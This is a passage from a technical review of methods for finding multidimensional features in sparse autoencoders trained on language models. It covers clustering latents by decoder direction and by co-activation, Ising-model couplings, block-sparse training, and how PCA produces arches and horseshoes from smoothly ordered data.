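The bound disappears once $k$ reaches $d_i$, and an SAE that keeps a hundred latents per token could easily use two for a circle. Dalili and Mahdavi therefore also examine which solutions have lower loss. Suppose the loss is half the squared error plus $\lambda$ times the sum of the latents' strengths, and two perpendicular latents $v$ and $w$ already span the plane. For a point with both coordinates above $\lambda$, the penalty makes each optimal strength too small by $\lambda$, which leaves an error of $\lambda(v+w)$. A new latent along the diagonal,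 $(v+w)/\sqrt2$, has an inner product of $\sqrt2\,\lambda$ with that error, while the penalty adds only $\lambda$ per unit of strength. Adding this latent therefore lowers the loss, even though the SAE could already reach every point in the plane. The same argument works for any other new direction in the plane. It does not cover SAEs that keep only the $k$ strongest latents, and it does not show that training reaches such a solution.

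There is also some evidence against the premise that latents representing the same feature have similar decoder directions. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on synthetic circles and spheres. On a circle of fixed radius, the loss kept improving up to dozens of latents. When the distance from the center varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension. In a plane, that probably means four latents, one in each direction along two perpendicular axes. No two of these have a positive cosine similarity, so clustering by similarity would miss the plane.

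This is a worry because GPT-2's weekday cloud is a cone, in which the distance from the center varies. The problem may not affect weekdays because there are only seven, and each is roughly a ray that one latent can reconstruct at any intensity. If seven latents are evenly spaced in a plane, neighbors are 51° apart and have a cosine of 0.62. With twelve latents for the months, the cosine between neighbors is 0.87. If this explanation is right, the method should do worst on features that vary continuously in both meaning and intensity.

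### The algorithm

The procedure has five steps:

1. Compute the cosine similarity between every pair of decoder directions.
2. Cluster the latents. In the simplest version, link every pair whose similarity exceeds a threshold $T$, and make each connected set of latents a cluster.
3. For each cluster $R$, run the SAE on a large set of activations and keep only the contributions of that cluster's latents: $$r(x) = \sum_{i\in R} \mathrm{ReLU}(Ex)_i\, D_i .$$ Leave out any activation for which no latent in $R$ is active.
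4. Run PCA on the reconstructions $r(x)$.
5. Plot pairs of components and look for shapes, or compute the separability and mixture indices.

For GPT-2, Engels and colleagues replaced the simple version of step 2 with spectral clustering, which uses the leading eigenvectors of a matrix built from the similarities to give each latent a few coordinates, then groups latents with nearby coordinates. The researcher chooses the number of clusters, and every latent is assigned to a cluster. For Mistral 7B, Engels and colleagues linked each latent to its two nearest neighbors, removed links with a cosine below 0.5, and treated each connected set as a cluster.

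Engels and colleagues argue that clusters from a thresholded graph span nearly perpendicular subspaces, as their theory of multidimensional superposition requires. A threshold of 0.5 enforces this only loosely, since directions in different clusters can be just 60° apart. The graph also doesn't link latents whose cosine similarity is strongly negative, so two latents that point in opposite directions along the same line can land in different clusters.

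The activation for a "Monday" token contains much besides the weekday. Step 3 makes the plots readable by restricting the reconstruction to one cluster, which removes most of this other information. But the restriction can also create a shape that the original activations don't have. Every $r(x)$ is a sum of the cluster's decoder directions with non-negative weights, so if only one latent is active at a time, the plot will show straight spokes however the original activations were arranged. Projecting the original activations onto the plane found from the cluster is a useful check. Engels and colleagues did so for Mistral's activations on weekday questions, and the circle was still there.

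The researchers first tested the pipeline on synthetic data in ten dimensions. Half the points lay on a unit circle in one plane and half on a unit circle in a perpendicular plane. They trained an SAE with 64 latents, and the latents that remained in use lay almost exactly in one plane or the other. Spectral clustering separated the two sets perfectly, and the restricted reconstructions recovered both circles almost exactly. However, the test was easy because the circles were never present together, their radius was fixed, and the researchers told the algorithm to find two clusters.

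### Searches in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B

Engels and colleagues grouped the roughly 25,000 latents of an SAE for layer 7 of GPT-2 into 1,000 clusters, about 25 latents per cluster, and scored them. They inspected about 500 of these clusters by eye and found the three calendar circles. Their SAE for layer 8 of Mistral 7B had 65,536 latents, which they grouped into about 2,700 clusters of 2 to 1,000 latents. They inspected about 2,000 of these and found circles for weekdays and months, but no other shape that was obviously interesting and clearly irreducible.

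In total, about 2,500 inspected clusters yielded five readable circles, all about the calendar. The Mistral circles have some convincing details. Tokens about the weekend fall between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" falls between December and January, which is the kind of continuity Olah looks for.

Engels and colleagues offer four possible explanations for the low yield, without choosing between them: they may have failed to interpret some of the high-scoring clusters, most multidimensional features may need more than two dimensions, the clustering may be too weak, or there may be few such features to find. Dalili and Mahdavi's results give some support to the idea that the clustering is too weak. They selected 77 latents in the Mistral SAE that respond to the names of months, and the 12 that contributed most supplied only 28% of the group's total activation. When a concept is spread across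 so many latents, a cluster of similar directions may easily contain only part of it.

The result for weekdays does not depend much on the exact settings. Engels and colleagues varied the threshold and the number of neighbors for Mistral, and measured how well the best cluster matched the weekday cluster they had already found. The number of neighbors made little difference. All the latents merged into one cluster when the threshold was low, and each was alone when it was high, but the weekday cluster appeared across a reasonably wide range in between. This is little evidence about other features, which might appear only at untested thresholds.

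### Other clustering methods

HDBSCAN is an algorithm that groups points in dense regions and labels everything else as noise, so the user does not have to choose the number of clusters. Team Steer's informal post *HDBSCAN is Surprisingly Effective at Finding Interpretable Clusters* applied it to the decoder directions of SAEs for GPT-2 Small and Google's Gemma 2 2B, with a minimum cluster size of three. It labelled over 90% of the Gemma latents as noise in every layer. In the best GPT-2 layer, it put about 35% of latents into clusters. Spectral clustering puts every latent into a group, including those HDBSCAN would label as noise, so the latents in many of the 1,000 GPT-2 groups may have little in common.

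The clusters that HDBSCAN did find are easy to read:

| GPT-2 layer | Latents | What they respond to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | "north", "southern", "West" and other compass words |
| 5 | 5 | uses of the word "side" |
| 5 | 8 | days of the week, and "yesterday" |
| 8 | 11 | cooking and ingredients |

Only the weekday cluster is described as resembling the circle that Engels and colleagues found, and its plot shows the eight decoder directions, not activations. The other clusters are families of related topics. Cooking latents could have similar directions just because each combines a shared "recipe" component with a component of its own, so their similarity doesn't imply that olive oil and baking times are positions on a common shape. North, south, east and west could plausibly form a circle, but they could just as well be four separate features that share a component for geography. Distinguishing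 these possibilities would require examining and testing the activations.

*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) groups latents by shared subspace instead of pairwise similarity. Its method, k-subspace clustering, assigns each latent to the low-dimensional subspace that fits it best, refits the subspaces, and repeats. It can therefore group latents whose decoder directions are perpendicular or opposite. Levinson ran it on 16,384 latents from Gemma 2 9B, once with 512 clusters and once with 768, and looked for triangles and tetrahedra in the restricted reconstructions. A model might represent uncertainty among three or four alternatives as such a shape, with one corner for each.

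This search found 13 candidate groups, each with 4 to 26 latents. Levinson warns of a "tiling artifact", in which several latents that each cover part of some variable form a triangle even though the model represents no mixture. In that case, the best single latent should predict the next token about as well as the position inside the triangle does. Position predicted better than the best latent on at least one of two sets of samples for only 5 of the 13 candidates. Levinson also assembled groups of latents at random, and three of them passed the geometric screening, but none passed the prediction test. A triangle in a restricted reconstruction is therefore weak evidence by itself that the model represents a mixture.

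Dalili and Mahdavi train an SAE whose latents are already grouped, so they don't need to cluster them afterwards. Their GPT-2 version has 4,096 groups of six latents and keeps the 20 strongest groups for each token. A linear classifier using a single group could identify which member of a family a token named (which weekday or which color, for example) 86% of the time, compared with 69% using up to six latents from the best ordinary SAE. The grouped SAE reconstructed activations slightly less well. In Mistral, one group contained a complete ring of months in calendar order. But a group is still only a candidate irreducible feature, since one group in GPT-2 responds to days, months, years and seasons, each in its own region.

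### How clustering by direction fails

The most basic problem is that the latents for one feature may not point in similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues note that an SAE can represent a manifold with a few latents that span its subspace and are all active together. These latents can be nearly perpendicular, like the axes of a plane. If latents instead cover separate regions of the manifold, those for adjacent regions may not have similar directions either. In Llama 3.1 8B, decoder similarity failed to separate latents for colors, days and temperature, while two measures based on co-activation did so fairly clearly.

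The opposite problem is feature splitting, where an SAE uses several latents for what looks like one concept. These latents can have high cosine similarities without forming any interesting shape. In Mistral's 4,096 dimensions, cosines between random directions have a standard deviation of about 0.016, so a cosine of 0.5 is almost certainly not due to chance. But a shared topic, several senses of one word, or two copies of the same latent would explain it as well as a circle would.

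Dalili and Mahdavi provide a rough way to check how common flat shapes are. They clustered the same kinds of SAE latents and divided each cluster's size by the number of principal components needed to explain 80% of the variance among its directions. Ten latents on a flat ring would score 5, while twenty-five perpendicular directions, which have no redundancy beyond their shared mean, would score 1.25. The median score was 2.18 for GPT-2 and 1.67 for Mistral. Dalili and Mahdavi correctly treat these figures as evidence of redundancy, but the figures also suggest that a typical cluster is far from a ring in a plane.

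Some very similar latents are probably by-products of training. In several SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Michaud and colleagues found between 10 and 100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbor. In the one SAE they examined more closely, all of those neighbors were dead, meaning they never activated on a dataset of over 250 million tokens. They have no firm explanation, but wonder whether the SAE had started to cover a manifold and then lost some latents when they came too close together. An SAE for the image model InceptionV1 had far more near-identical pairs, which may be duplicates.

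How well decoder directions cluster seems to vary between models. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports no meaningful clusters among the decoder directions of SAEs for text embeddings. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024) describes an intermediate case in InceptionV1, with clear structure within families such as curve detectors but blurred boundaries between families.

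Choosing too few clusters puts unrelated families in the same plot, and choosing too many breaks a ring into arcs. Linking nearest neighbors can also break up a ring, since three near-copies of a Monday latent would each have the other two as nearest neighbors and could drop out together. Chains of links can merge two families through a single similar pair, which may be why some Mistral clusters grew so large.

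Even when the right latents are grouped together, a plot of principal components may not show important structure. *Calendar feature geometry in GPT-2 layer 8 residual stream* describes a direction among the latents for calendar years that put events, people and concepts in historical order, but this direction was not one of the principal components of the decoder directions.

### What a search costs

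An SAE with $m$ latents has $m(m-1)/2$ pairs to compare, so doubling the number of latents roughly quadruples the work. Storing the full similarity matrix as 32-bit numbers takes $4m^2$ bytes.

| SAE | Latents | Pairs | Full matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B (Levinson) | 16,384 | 134 million | 1.1 GB |
| GPT-2 (Engels and colleagues) | 24,576 | 302 million | 2.4 GB |
| Mistral 7B (Engels and colleagues) | 65,536 | 2.1 billion | 17 GB |
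| Gemma 2 2B (Michaud and colleagues) | 262,144 | 34 billion | 275 GB |

A program can compute the similarity matrix in blocks and keep only each latent's nearest neighbors, which leaves at most 131,072 links for Mistral. Spectral clustering is much more demanding than computing similarities. Engels and colleagues had difficulty running it on all 65,536 latents at once, so they switched to the neighbor graph.

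Clustering requires only the decoder, but the reconstructions require activations, which come from running the language model. Engels and colleagues took about 60 hours to collect Mistral's activations on a billion tokens, and another 36 hours to train the SAEs on one V100 GPU. A search can reuse the stored activations for every cluster, but each reconstruction plot still took up to 10 minutes for GPT-2 and 20 minutes for Mistral. At those limits, 500 GPT-2 plots would take 83 hours of computing and 2,000 Mistral plots would take 667 hours, although multiple machines can produce plots in parallel.

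Human inspection is harder to speed up in this way. Looking through 2,500 clusters at one minute each takes about 42 hours. Ranking the clusters by the two indices first could save most of that time, but it only helps find features whose latents the clustering has already grouped together.

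## Grouping latents by when they fire

Clustering by decoder direction misses a multidimensional feature if its latents point in perpendicular or opposite directions. An alternative is to compare the tokens on which latents are active. Latents may belong to the same feature if they are active together often, or less often than chance would predict. Researchers have tried simple counts, which mostly detect the first pattern, and the Ising model, a statistical model from physics that can detect both. These methods have found some plausible groups that cosine similarity missed. But latents that are related only by topic can show the same patterns, and there is little evidence so far that the Ising model does better than a simple count.

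### Simple measures of co-activation

Let $p_i$ be the share of tokens on which latent $i$ is active, and $p_{ij}$ the share on which $i$ and $j$ are both active. Three common measures are the conditional probability, the pointwise mutual information (PMI) and the correlation between the two on/off patterns, known as the phi coefficient:

$$P(j\mid i)=\frac{p_{ij}}{p_i},\qquad \mathrm{PMI}=\log_2\frac{p_{ij}}{p_i\,p_j},\qquad \phi=\frac{p_{ij}-p_i\,p_j}{\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)\,p_j(1-p_j)}} .$$

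They can disagree badly, as four made-up pairs show:

| Pair of latents | Conditional probability | PMI (bits) | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each on 1% of tokens, together on 0.5% | 0.5 | 5.6 | 0.49 |
| One on 1%, an unrelated one on 90% | 0.9 (given the rarer) | 0 | 0 |
| Each on 10 tokens in a million, together on one | 0.1 | 13.3 | 0.10 |
| Each on 1%, together on one token in a million | 0.0001 | −6.6 | −0.01 |

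Conditional probability is high for any latent paired with one that is nearly always active. PMI is very high for two rare latents that fire together just once. Phi avoids both problems, but it is close to zero for the last pair, even though chance alone would make those two latents fire together on 100 tokens in a million. If two latents are each active on a share $p$ of tokens, phi can't fall below $-p/(1-p)$, which is close to zero for any sparse latent.

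### Topics in Gemma 2 2B

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) used measures like these to compare when latents fire with their decoder directions. They took an SAE with about 16,000 latents for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and ran 50,000 documents through the model. Two latents co-occurred if both fired anywhere in the same 256-token block. The researchers then applied spectral clustering to the co-occurrence scores, without using the decoder directions.

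With two clusters, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English cluster split roughly into one for short messages and dialogue and one for scientific papers. Li and colleagues also clustered the latents by cosine similarity and measured how well the two clusterings agreed. The agreement was 954 standard deviations higher than with randomly permuted labels. A classifier that predicted a latent's co-occurrence cluster from its decoder direction beat the same classifier on random directions by 74 standard deviations. Of the five co-occurrence measures they tried, the phi coefficient matched the geometry best.

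These figures show that direction and co-occurrence are related, but not that the relationship is strong. With 16,000 latents, even a modest association can be many standard deviations from chance. The clusters are also far too broad to be candidate multidimensional features. Latents for "Monday" and "Tuesday" can both fire in a 256-token block that contains a timetable, but so can latents for everything else in the timetable. Finding individual features requires comparing latents on the same token.

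### Compact capture, shattering and dilution

What one should expect to see on a single token depends on how the SAE represents the feature. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three possibilities. In compact capture, a small fixed set of latents $S^*$ reconstructs every point $x$ on the manifold to within some error $\varepsilon$:

$$\Big\lVert x-\sum_{i\in S^*} z_i(x)\,D_i\Big\rVert\le\varepsilon .$$

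Here $z_i(x)$ is the strength of latent $i$, $D_i$ is its decoder direction, and $S^*$ contains no more latents than the manifold's flat subspace has dimensions. These latents tend to be active together. In shattering, each latent covers its own region of the manifold, and few or none of the others are active there. In dilution, several latents are active at each point, and the set of active latents changes gradually along the manifold. The total number of latents is much larger than the number of dimensions, often by a factor of ten.

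Bhalla and colleagues prove that an idealized encoder achieves compact capture under certain conditions. One condition is that every pair of decoder directions in the whole SAE has a cosine similarity below $1/(2k-1)$ in absolute value, where $k$ is the number of dimensions. For a circle, $k = 2$ and the limit is 1/3. The Mistral SAE in which Engels and colleagues found weekdays has many pairs above 0.5, so the theorem does not apply to it.

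A search for positive co-activation fails in cases of shattering. Suppose a model represents morning, afternoon and night as three points on a ring, 120° apart, and an SAE has one latent for each. If each token refers to at most one time of day, no two of these latents are ever active together, so the conditional probability is zero for every pair. If each latent is active on 1% of tokens, phi is −0.01. A method that links latents with high co-activation leaves all three unconnected. Clustering by direction would miss them too, since their cosine similarities are −0.5. The evidence that they belong together is that they never fire on the same token, although each pair would do so on about 100 tokens per million if the latents fired independently.

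### The Ising model

Physicists developed the Ising model to describe magnets, in which each atom points up or down and influences the others. Bhalla and colleagues apply it to latents by setting $s_i=+1$ if latent $i$ is active on a token and $s_i=-1$ if it is not. The model gives each pattern of active latents the probability

$$p(s)=\frac1Z\,\exp\Big(\sum_i h_i s_i+\tfrac12\sum_{i\ne j}s_i\,J_{ij}\,s_j\Big).$$

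The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities of all patterns add up to 1, and the factor of ½ corrects for the second sum counting every pair twice.

The field $h_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ is active in general. The coupling $J_{ij}$ is positive if $i$ and $j$ tend to be in the same state and negative if they tend to be in opposite states, with every other latent held fixed. Writing out the four possible states of a pair gives

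$$J_{ij}=\frac14\ln\frac{P(\text{both})\,P(\text{neither})}{P(\text{only }i)\,P(\text{only }j)} ,$$

where the probabilities are conditional on the other latents.

The coupling treats co-firing and exclusion much more evenly than phi does. If the pairs in the table above were the only latents, the first pair would have a coupling of 1.32 and the last −1.16, compared with phi coefficients of 0.49 and −0.01. Bhalla and colleagues therefore group latents by the absolute value $|J_{ij}|$, so a strong coupling of either sign is evidence that two latents belong together.

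Couplings can also remove indirect correlation. Suppose one latent marks recipes and is active on 10% of tokens. Latents for "oven" and "garlic" are each active on 10% of recipe tokens and 0.1% of other tokens, and are otherwise independent. They fire together about eight times as often as they would by chance, but only because both occur in recipes. Given whether the recipe latent is active, "oven" provides no further information about "garlic", so their coupling is zero. A zero coupling means that two latents are independent given all the others. For Gaussian data, a zero in the inverse of the covariance matrix means the same thing, but SAE strengths are mostly zero and far from Gaussian.

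The correction works only for causes that the model includes. If no latent marked recipes, "oven" and "garlic" would have a coupling of about 0.58 and could end up in the same group. The theorem about zero couplings also assumes that every pattern of active latents has positive probability. An SAE that keeps exactly $k$ latents per token violates this, because the states of all the other latents determine the state of the last one. Bhalla and colleagues ran their search on a BatchTopK SAE, which fixes the number of active latents only on average over a batch, so the problem is probably milder there.

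They summarize the signs within a group $G$ by its signed cohesion, the average sign over all pairs:

$$\rho(G)=\frac{1}{\binom{|G|}{2}}\sum_{a<b}\operatorname{sign}(J_{ab}).$$

Compact capture should produce a small group with cohesion near 1, and shattering should produce a larger group with cohesion near −1. Dilution falls in between. For example, if twelve latents lie around a ring, with positive couplings between latents one or two steps apart and negative couplings between all others, there are 24 positive and 42 negative pairs. The cohesion is then (24 − 42)/66 ≈ −0.27.

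### Fitting the model and extracting groups

Fitting the Ising model exactly would require summing over every possible pattern, and 512 latents have about $10^{154}$ patterns. Bhalla and colleagues use pseudo-likelihood instead, which predicts one latent at a time from the observed states of all the others:

$$P(s_i=+1\mid\text{rest})=\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-2\,(h_i+\sum_{j\ne i}J_{ij}s_j)\big)} .$$

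This is ordinary logistic regression. The result is guaranteed to match the exact fit only with infinite data, though the method works well in practice (*Learning and Testing Inverse Statistical Problems For Interacting Systems Undergoing Phase Transition*, 2025).

The full procedure, as Bhalla and colleagues describe it for their synthetic data, is:

1. Record which latents are active on each input, discarding their strengths.
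2. Fit all the fields and couplings with L-BFGS, a standard optimizer, keeping $J_{ij}=J_{ji}$ throughout.
3. Choose how strongly to penalize couplings with the extended Bayesian information criterion, which demands more evidence for each coupling when there are more latents to choose from.
4. Apply Louvain community detection to $|J|$. This algorithm looks for groups with unusually strong links inside them.
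5. Run PCA on each group's strengths and look for a sharp drop in variance after the first few components, which suggests a low-dimensional shape.

The last step matters most under dilution, which seems to be the most common case. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that trained SAEs are mostly in this regime, and they expect well-defined groups under compact capture and shattering but not under dilution. A drop in variance doesn't establish irreducibility, since latitude and longitude would also leave only two large components.

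### The synthetic benchmark

Bhalla and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data, where they knew the right answer. They generated the data from eight shapes: circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls (sheets rolled into a spiral), helices, flat disks and line segments. They made six versions of each shape and placed each of the 48 instances in its own randomly oriented subspace of a 128-dimensional space. Every data point was the sum of one point from each of four randomly chosen instances, plus a little noise. They trained SAEs with 512 latents on two million of these points, allowing between 3 and 25 active latents per point.

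The couplings formed clear blocks matching the true shapes when about 8 to 16 latents were active, which makes sense because four random instances span about 10.5 dimensions on average. With fewer active latents, the SAE shared latents between shapes and the blocks were weak, while with more it used redundant latents and the blocks broke up. Decoding each recovered group on its own reproduced all eight kinds of shape, although the evidence is a set of plots, not a recovery rate.

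Some results are harder to reconcile with the theory. Capture, measured separately by how well a few latents reconstruct each shape, was best at about four active latents, well below the range with the clearest blocks. The theory also predicts that shattering produces strong negative couplings and clear groups, but blocks were weak in the SAEs with the fewest active latents, which the paper describes as shattering the shapes.

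The benchmark was also fairly easy. The dimensions of its 48 subspaces add up to 126, so they could all have been perpendicular in the 128-dimensional space. Bhalla and colleagues define superposition as needing more dimensions than the space has, so the benchmark has none by their definition, although random subspaces do overlap somewhat. The instances also vary less than their number suggests. The researchers rescaled each one to a standard size, which made all six circles identical except for their orientation, and did the same to the spheres, disks and segments.

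The benchmark's four active instances are chosen uniformly at random, but real concepts aren't independent. Weather terms occur near place names, and ingredients near cooking methods. The benchmark therefore can't show how often the method merges separate concepts that tend to occur together.

### Results on Llama 3.1 8B

Bhalla and colleagues then trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. They selected the latents that best reconstructed each of several known concepts and measured how the reconstruction improved as they added more. It kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions of each shape, which is the main evidence for dilution. For calendar years, for example, some latents tracked the decade, while others fired on years ending in a particular digit. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, the research company's summary of the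 work, describes a temperature manifold with a latent for cold weather that fires at one end and a latent for extreme heat that fires at the other.

To compare ways of grouping latents, Bhalla and colleagues took the top three latents for each of three concepts: colors, days and temperature. They computed five measures for every pair:

| Measure | Separation of the three concepts |
|---|---|
| Ising coupling | among the two clearest |
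| Conditional co-activation probability | among the two clearest |
| Pointwise mutual information | not singled out either way |
| Correlation of strengths | failed |
| Cosine similarity of decoder directions | failed |

Nine latents form only 36 pairs, 9 within a concept and 27 between concepts. There are 280 ways to divide nine latents into three groups of three, so a perfect division is unlikely to happen by chance. But colors, days and temperature are also different topics, and Li and colleagues had already found that co-occurrence can separate topics. Latents for weekdays and months would be a harder test, since both are about the calendar but are represented on separate circles.

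The comparison also gives little reason to prefer the Ising model. Conditional probability, which takes one division per pair, did about as well. Its success implies that latents for the same concept were often active together, so these groups weren't shattered. The couplings' main advantage is in finding latents that exclude one another, which this experiment doesn't test.

For the unsupervised search, the researchers used an SAE with 32,768 latents, about 64 of them active per token. The search recovered groups for temperature, colors and political bias. The paper describes temperature as a line and political bias as one-dimensional, so only color, which forms a curved bowl in three dimensions, is a clear candidate for an irreducible multidimensional feature. The paper doesn't name the days of the week among the recovered groups.

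The search also found a group of latents that nobody had been looking for, which tracks uncertainty in scientific text, such as measurement error and imprecision. This is promising for a method meant to generate hypotheses. But uncertainty could also be one-dimensional, and the paper reports no intervention to test whether the model uses this group. Bhalla and colleagues call recovery after training "possible but unreliable", because latents that respond to several things blur the co-activation signal.

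### When co-activation is misleading

Which latents fire together depends on the text as well as the network. *Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features* built graphs of related latents from general web text and from a biology dataset. Some of the structure appeared in both datasets and some in only one. A group that appears in only one dataset may reflect what that dataset tends to mention together.

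Peng and colleagues show how correlated latents can create a convincing shape. They picked twelve latents for months and eight for colors from their largest SAE, and ran PCA on how strongly the latents fired, ignoring the decoder directions. Both cases showed clear geometric structure, which fits their view that separate but correlated features can look like a manifold. In the images used for the color plot, such correlations could arise because a painting with a lot of orange probably has some red and yellow too. Grouping latents by co-activation therefore selects for the correlations that can produce a shape in a PCA plot.

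Exclusion can also be misleading because SAEs are prone to feature absorption, in which a specific latent fires in place of a more general one on some inputs. For example, a latent for mathematics might be inactive on geometry texts because the geometry latent already covers them. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues that absorption turns a hierarchy of concepts into mutually exclusive categories. This would produce a negative coupling between "mathematics" and "geometry" even if neither is part of a curved manifold. The mixture condition has a similar problem, since separate directions for dog breeds would be just as exclusive as points on a ring.

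Co-activation can also miss real similarity. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) compared cosine similarity with co-activation for all 14,535 pairs of emotion directions in a Gemma model, using about 830,000 tokens of text. The two measures broadly agreed, but some emotions with similar directions tended to occur one at a time, so co-activation understated their similarity. These were directions for chosen emotions rather than SAE latents, but latents for neighboring points on a ring could easily behave the same way.

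### Costs at scale

An SAE with 32,768 latents has about 537 million possible pairs. Simply counting how often each pair fires together is still manageable, because a token with 64 active latents adds to only 2,016 of the counts, and storing all the counts takes about 2 GB at four bytes each.

Fitting couplings takes much more computation. A straightforward calculation on one million tokens takes about $10^{15}$ multiplications per pass, and the optimization takes many passes for each penalty tested. Because only 64 latents are active per token, the computation can be cut by a factor of about 500.

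The amount of text may be a bigger constraint. If all latents were equally common and independent, each would be active on one token in 512, and two of them would coincide about four times per million tokens. About 2% of pairs, or 12 million, would never coincide in a million tokens by chance. Reducing the expected number of these false exclusions below one would take over five million tokens, or over 500 million for latents ten times rarer. A penalty on the couplings reduces false links but can also remove real exclusions between rare latents.

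Fitting each latent separately with the LASSO, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to zero, takes less computation. *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso* puts the computation for each variable at order $np\min(n,p)$, with $n$ samples and $p$ variables. It reports that graphs with more than 1,000 variables were easy to handle, but an SAE can have a hundred times that many latents.

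The forum post *preliminary results on building graphs from saes* therefore uses correlation to choose a short list of possible neighbors for each latent before running the LASSO. Its author applied this to an SAE with 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 27B, repeated the process on 30 samples of text, and ran it each time on shuffled data as well:

| Samples in which a link appeared | Links found | Expected from shuffled data |
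|---|---|---|
| at least 1 | 204,609 | 196,273 |
| at least 2 | 57,047 | 1,981 |
| at least 3 | 31,429 | 110 |
| all 30 | 302 | 0 |

Nearly all the links from a single sample could be noise, so the analysis is clearly worth repeating on more samples. The most stable links formed groups for possessive pronouns, forms of "to be", and negations. These are sensible families of grammatical latents, but nothing suggests that they form curved shapes. Shuffling each latent separately removes every relationship between latents, so it controls for coincidences but not for shared topics. The initial short list also makes shattered features harder to find, because correlations as weak as −0.01 are unlikely to make the list.

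### Learning groups during training

Some of the researchers who developed the Ising method have since trained the groups directly, as Dalili and Mahdavi also do. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) introduces block-sparse featurizers, which activate whole blocks of directions instead of individual latents. Coefficients within a block can be negative, so two directions can represent a full circle. On synthetic mixtures of manifolds, the best-matching block recovered on average 93% to 97% of the variance of each shape, compared with 53% for an ordinary SAE. In the image model InceptionV1, one block stayed active for curves at every orientation, whereas each SAE latent covered a narrow range of angles.

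The 53% figure comes from an SAE with ungrouped latents, so it is weak evidence about the Ising method. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) makes a fairer comparison by grouping the SAE's latents after training, using firing statistics that include partial correlation, which is closely related to the Ising coupling. On its benchmark of 64 line segments and 64 curved manifolds, block-sparse featurizers still have an advantage. The paper describes this as unsurprising because grouping by correlation may merge concepts that fire together. It doesn't test the Ising model itself.

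Training with blocks doesn't guarantee the right groups either. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) points out that even if a block has room for a whole concept, training may not put the whole concept there. It proposes guiding the training with labelled objects in images, which gives up some of the appeal of a search without labels.

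## Arcs and waves that principal component analysis draws from smooth data

However researchers group latents, they usually inspect a candidate group by rebuilding the activations from its latents, running PCA and plotting the components two at a time. These plots are easy to misread because PCA produces arcs and waves almost automatically when the points have a natural order and similarity falls off smoothly along it, as it might for years or temperatures. Some pairs of components even form loops when the data has nothing cyclic in it. The waves can still be meaningful, and in one language model there is good evidence that later computation depends on them.

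### Choosing which components to plot

Five components give ten pairs, and what a researcher sees can depend on which pair they plot. GPT-2's weekday ring is in the second and third components because the first tracks intensity.

The point is clearer in networks trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock). *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) shows PCA plots of the networks' embeddings, the learned vectors for the input numbers, beside a Fourier transform of each component. Each component is a wave that rises and falls as the input number increases. Plotting two components with the same frequency against each other gives a circle, while plotting two with different frequencies gives a Lissajous curve, the path of a point that oscillates horizontally at one frequency and vertically at another. A researcher who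 plotted only components with different frequencies could easily miss the circles.

### Why an ordered line gives an arch

Take many points in a fixed order, and let $t$ run from 0 at the first to 1 at the last. Suppose the squared distance between two activations grows in proportion to their separation in the order:

$$\lVert x_s-x_t\rVert^2=|s-t| .$$

By the Pythagorean theorem, this happens when every step along the order is perpendicular to all the earlier steps. Points on a straight line would instead have squared distances of $(s-t)^2$, and PCA would return a single component.

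The coordinates that PCA gives the points depend only on the distances between them. Each component's coordinates $u(t)$ form an eigenvector of the matrix of inner products between the centered points. For the distances above, inverting this matrix gives a second difference, so with many points the eigenvectors satisfy

$$-u''(t)=\mu\,u(t),\qquad u'(0)=u'(1)=0 .$$

The slope is zero at the ends because an end point has a neighbor on only one side. The solutions are $u_k(t)=\cos(\pi k t)$ with $\mu=\pi^2k^2$, and the variance along component $k$ is proportional to $1/\mu$. Since the numbers $1/k^2$ add up to $\pi^2/6$, component $k$ has a share

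$$\frac{6}{\pi^2k^2}$$

of the total variance, or 61%, 15% and 7% for the first three. If $x=\cos(\pi t)$ and $y=\cos(2\pi t)$, the double-angle formula gives

$$y=2x^2-1 ,$$

which is a parabola.

The points curve through many dimensions. PCA only rotates and projects, so it can't bend a straight line into an arch. But only one quantity varies along the curve, and the second component is a function of the first, so it would be a mistake to read the arch as two variables or as a ring with a piece missing.

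The separability index does not reveal this mistake, because one coordinate of the arch determines the other and the index grows without limit as the bins shrink, just as it does for a circle. The mixture index is more useful because, with $\epsilon=0.1$, a thin band along one arm of the arch contains about 48% of the points, compared with 22% for the best band on a circle.

Similarity can also fall off in other ways. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, solved the case where the dissimilarity between two points is $1-e^{-|s-t|}$, which grows more and more slowly as the points move apart. They used multidimensional scaling, a close relative of PCA that starts from a table of dissimilarities. The two leading components are approximately

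$$\sin\!\big(3.67\,(t-\tfrac12)\big)\quad\text{and}\quad\cos\!\big(6.39\,(t-\tfrac12)\big).$$

The second frequency is not quite double the first, so the curve is no longer a parabola. At the ends, the angle in the sine reaches 1.84 radians, past its peak at 1.57. The curve therefore turns back inwards over the outer 7% of points on each side, making the arch a horseshoe.

The data were 669 votes by 401 members of the US House of Representatives in 2005, with the distance between two members based on how often they disagreed. The plot showed two horseshoes, one for each party. The first component separated the parties, and the second and third each put the members of one party in order. In the idealized model of two parties, a plot of only the second and third components would show a cross. The order along the horseshoes mostly agreed with an advocacy group's ratings of how liberal each member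 was, so the order along a horseshoe can be real even though the shape carries no further information.

### Why a cycle gives a circle

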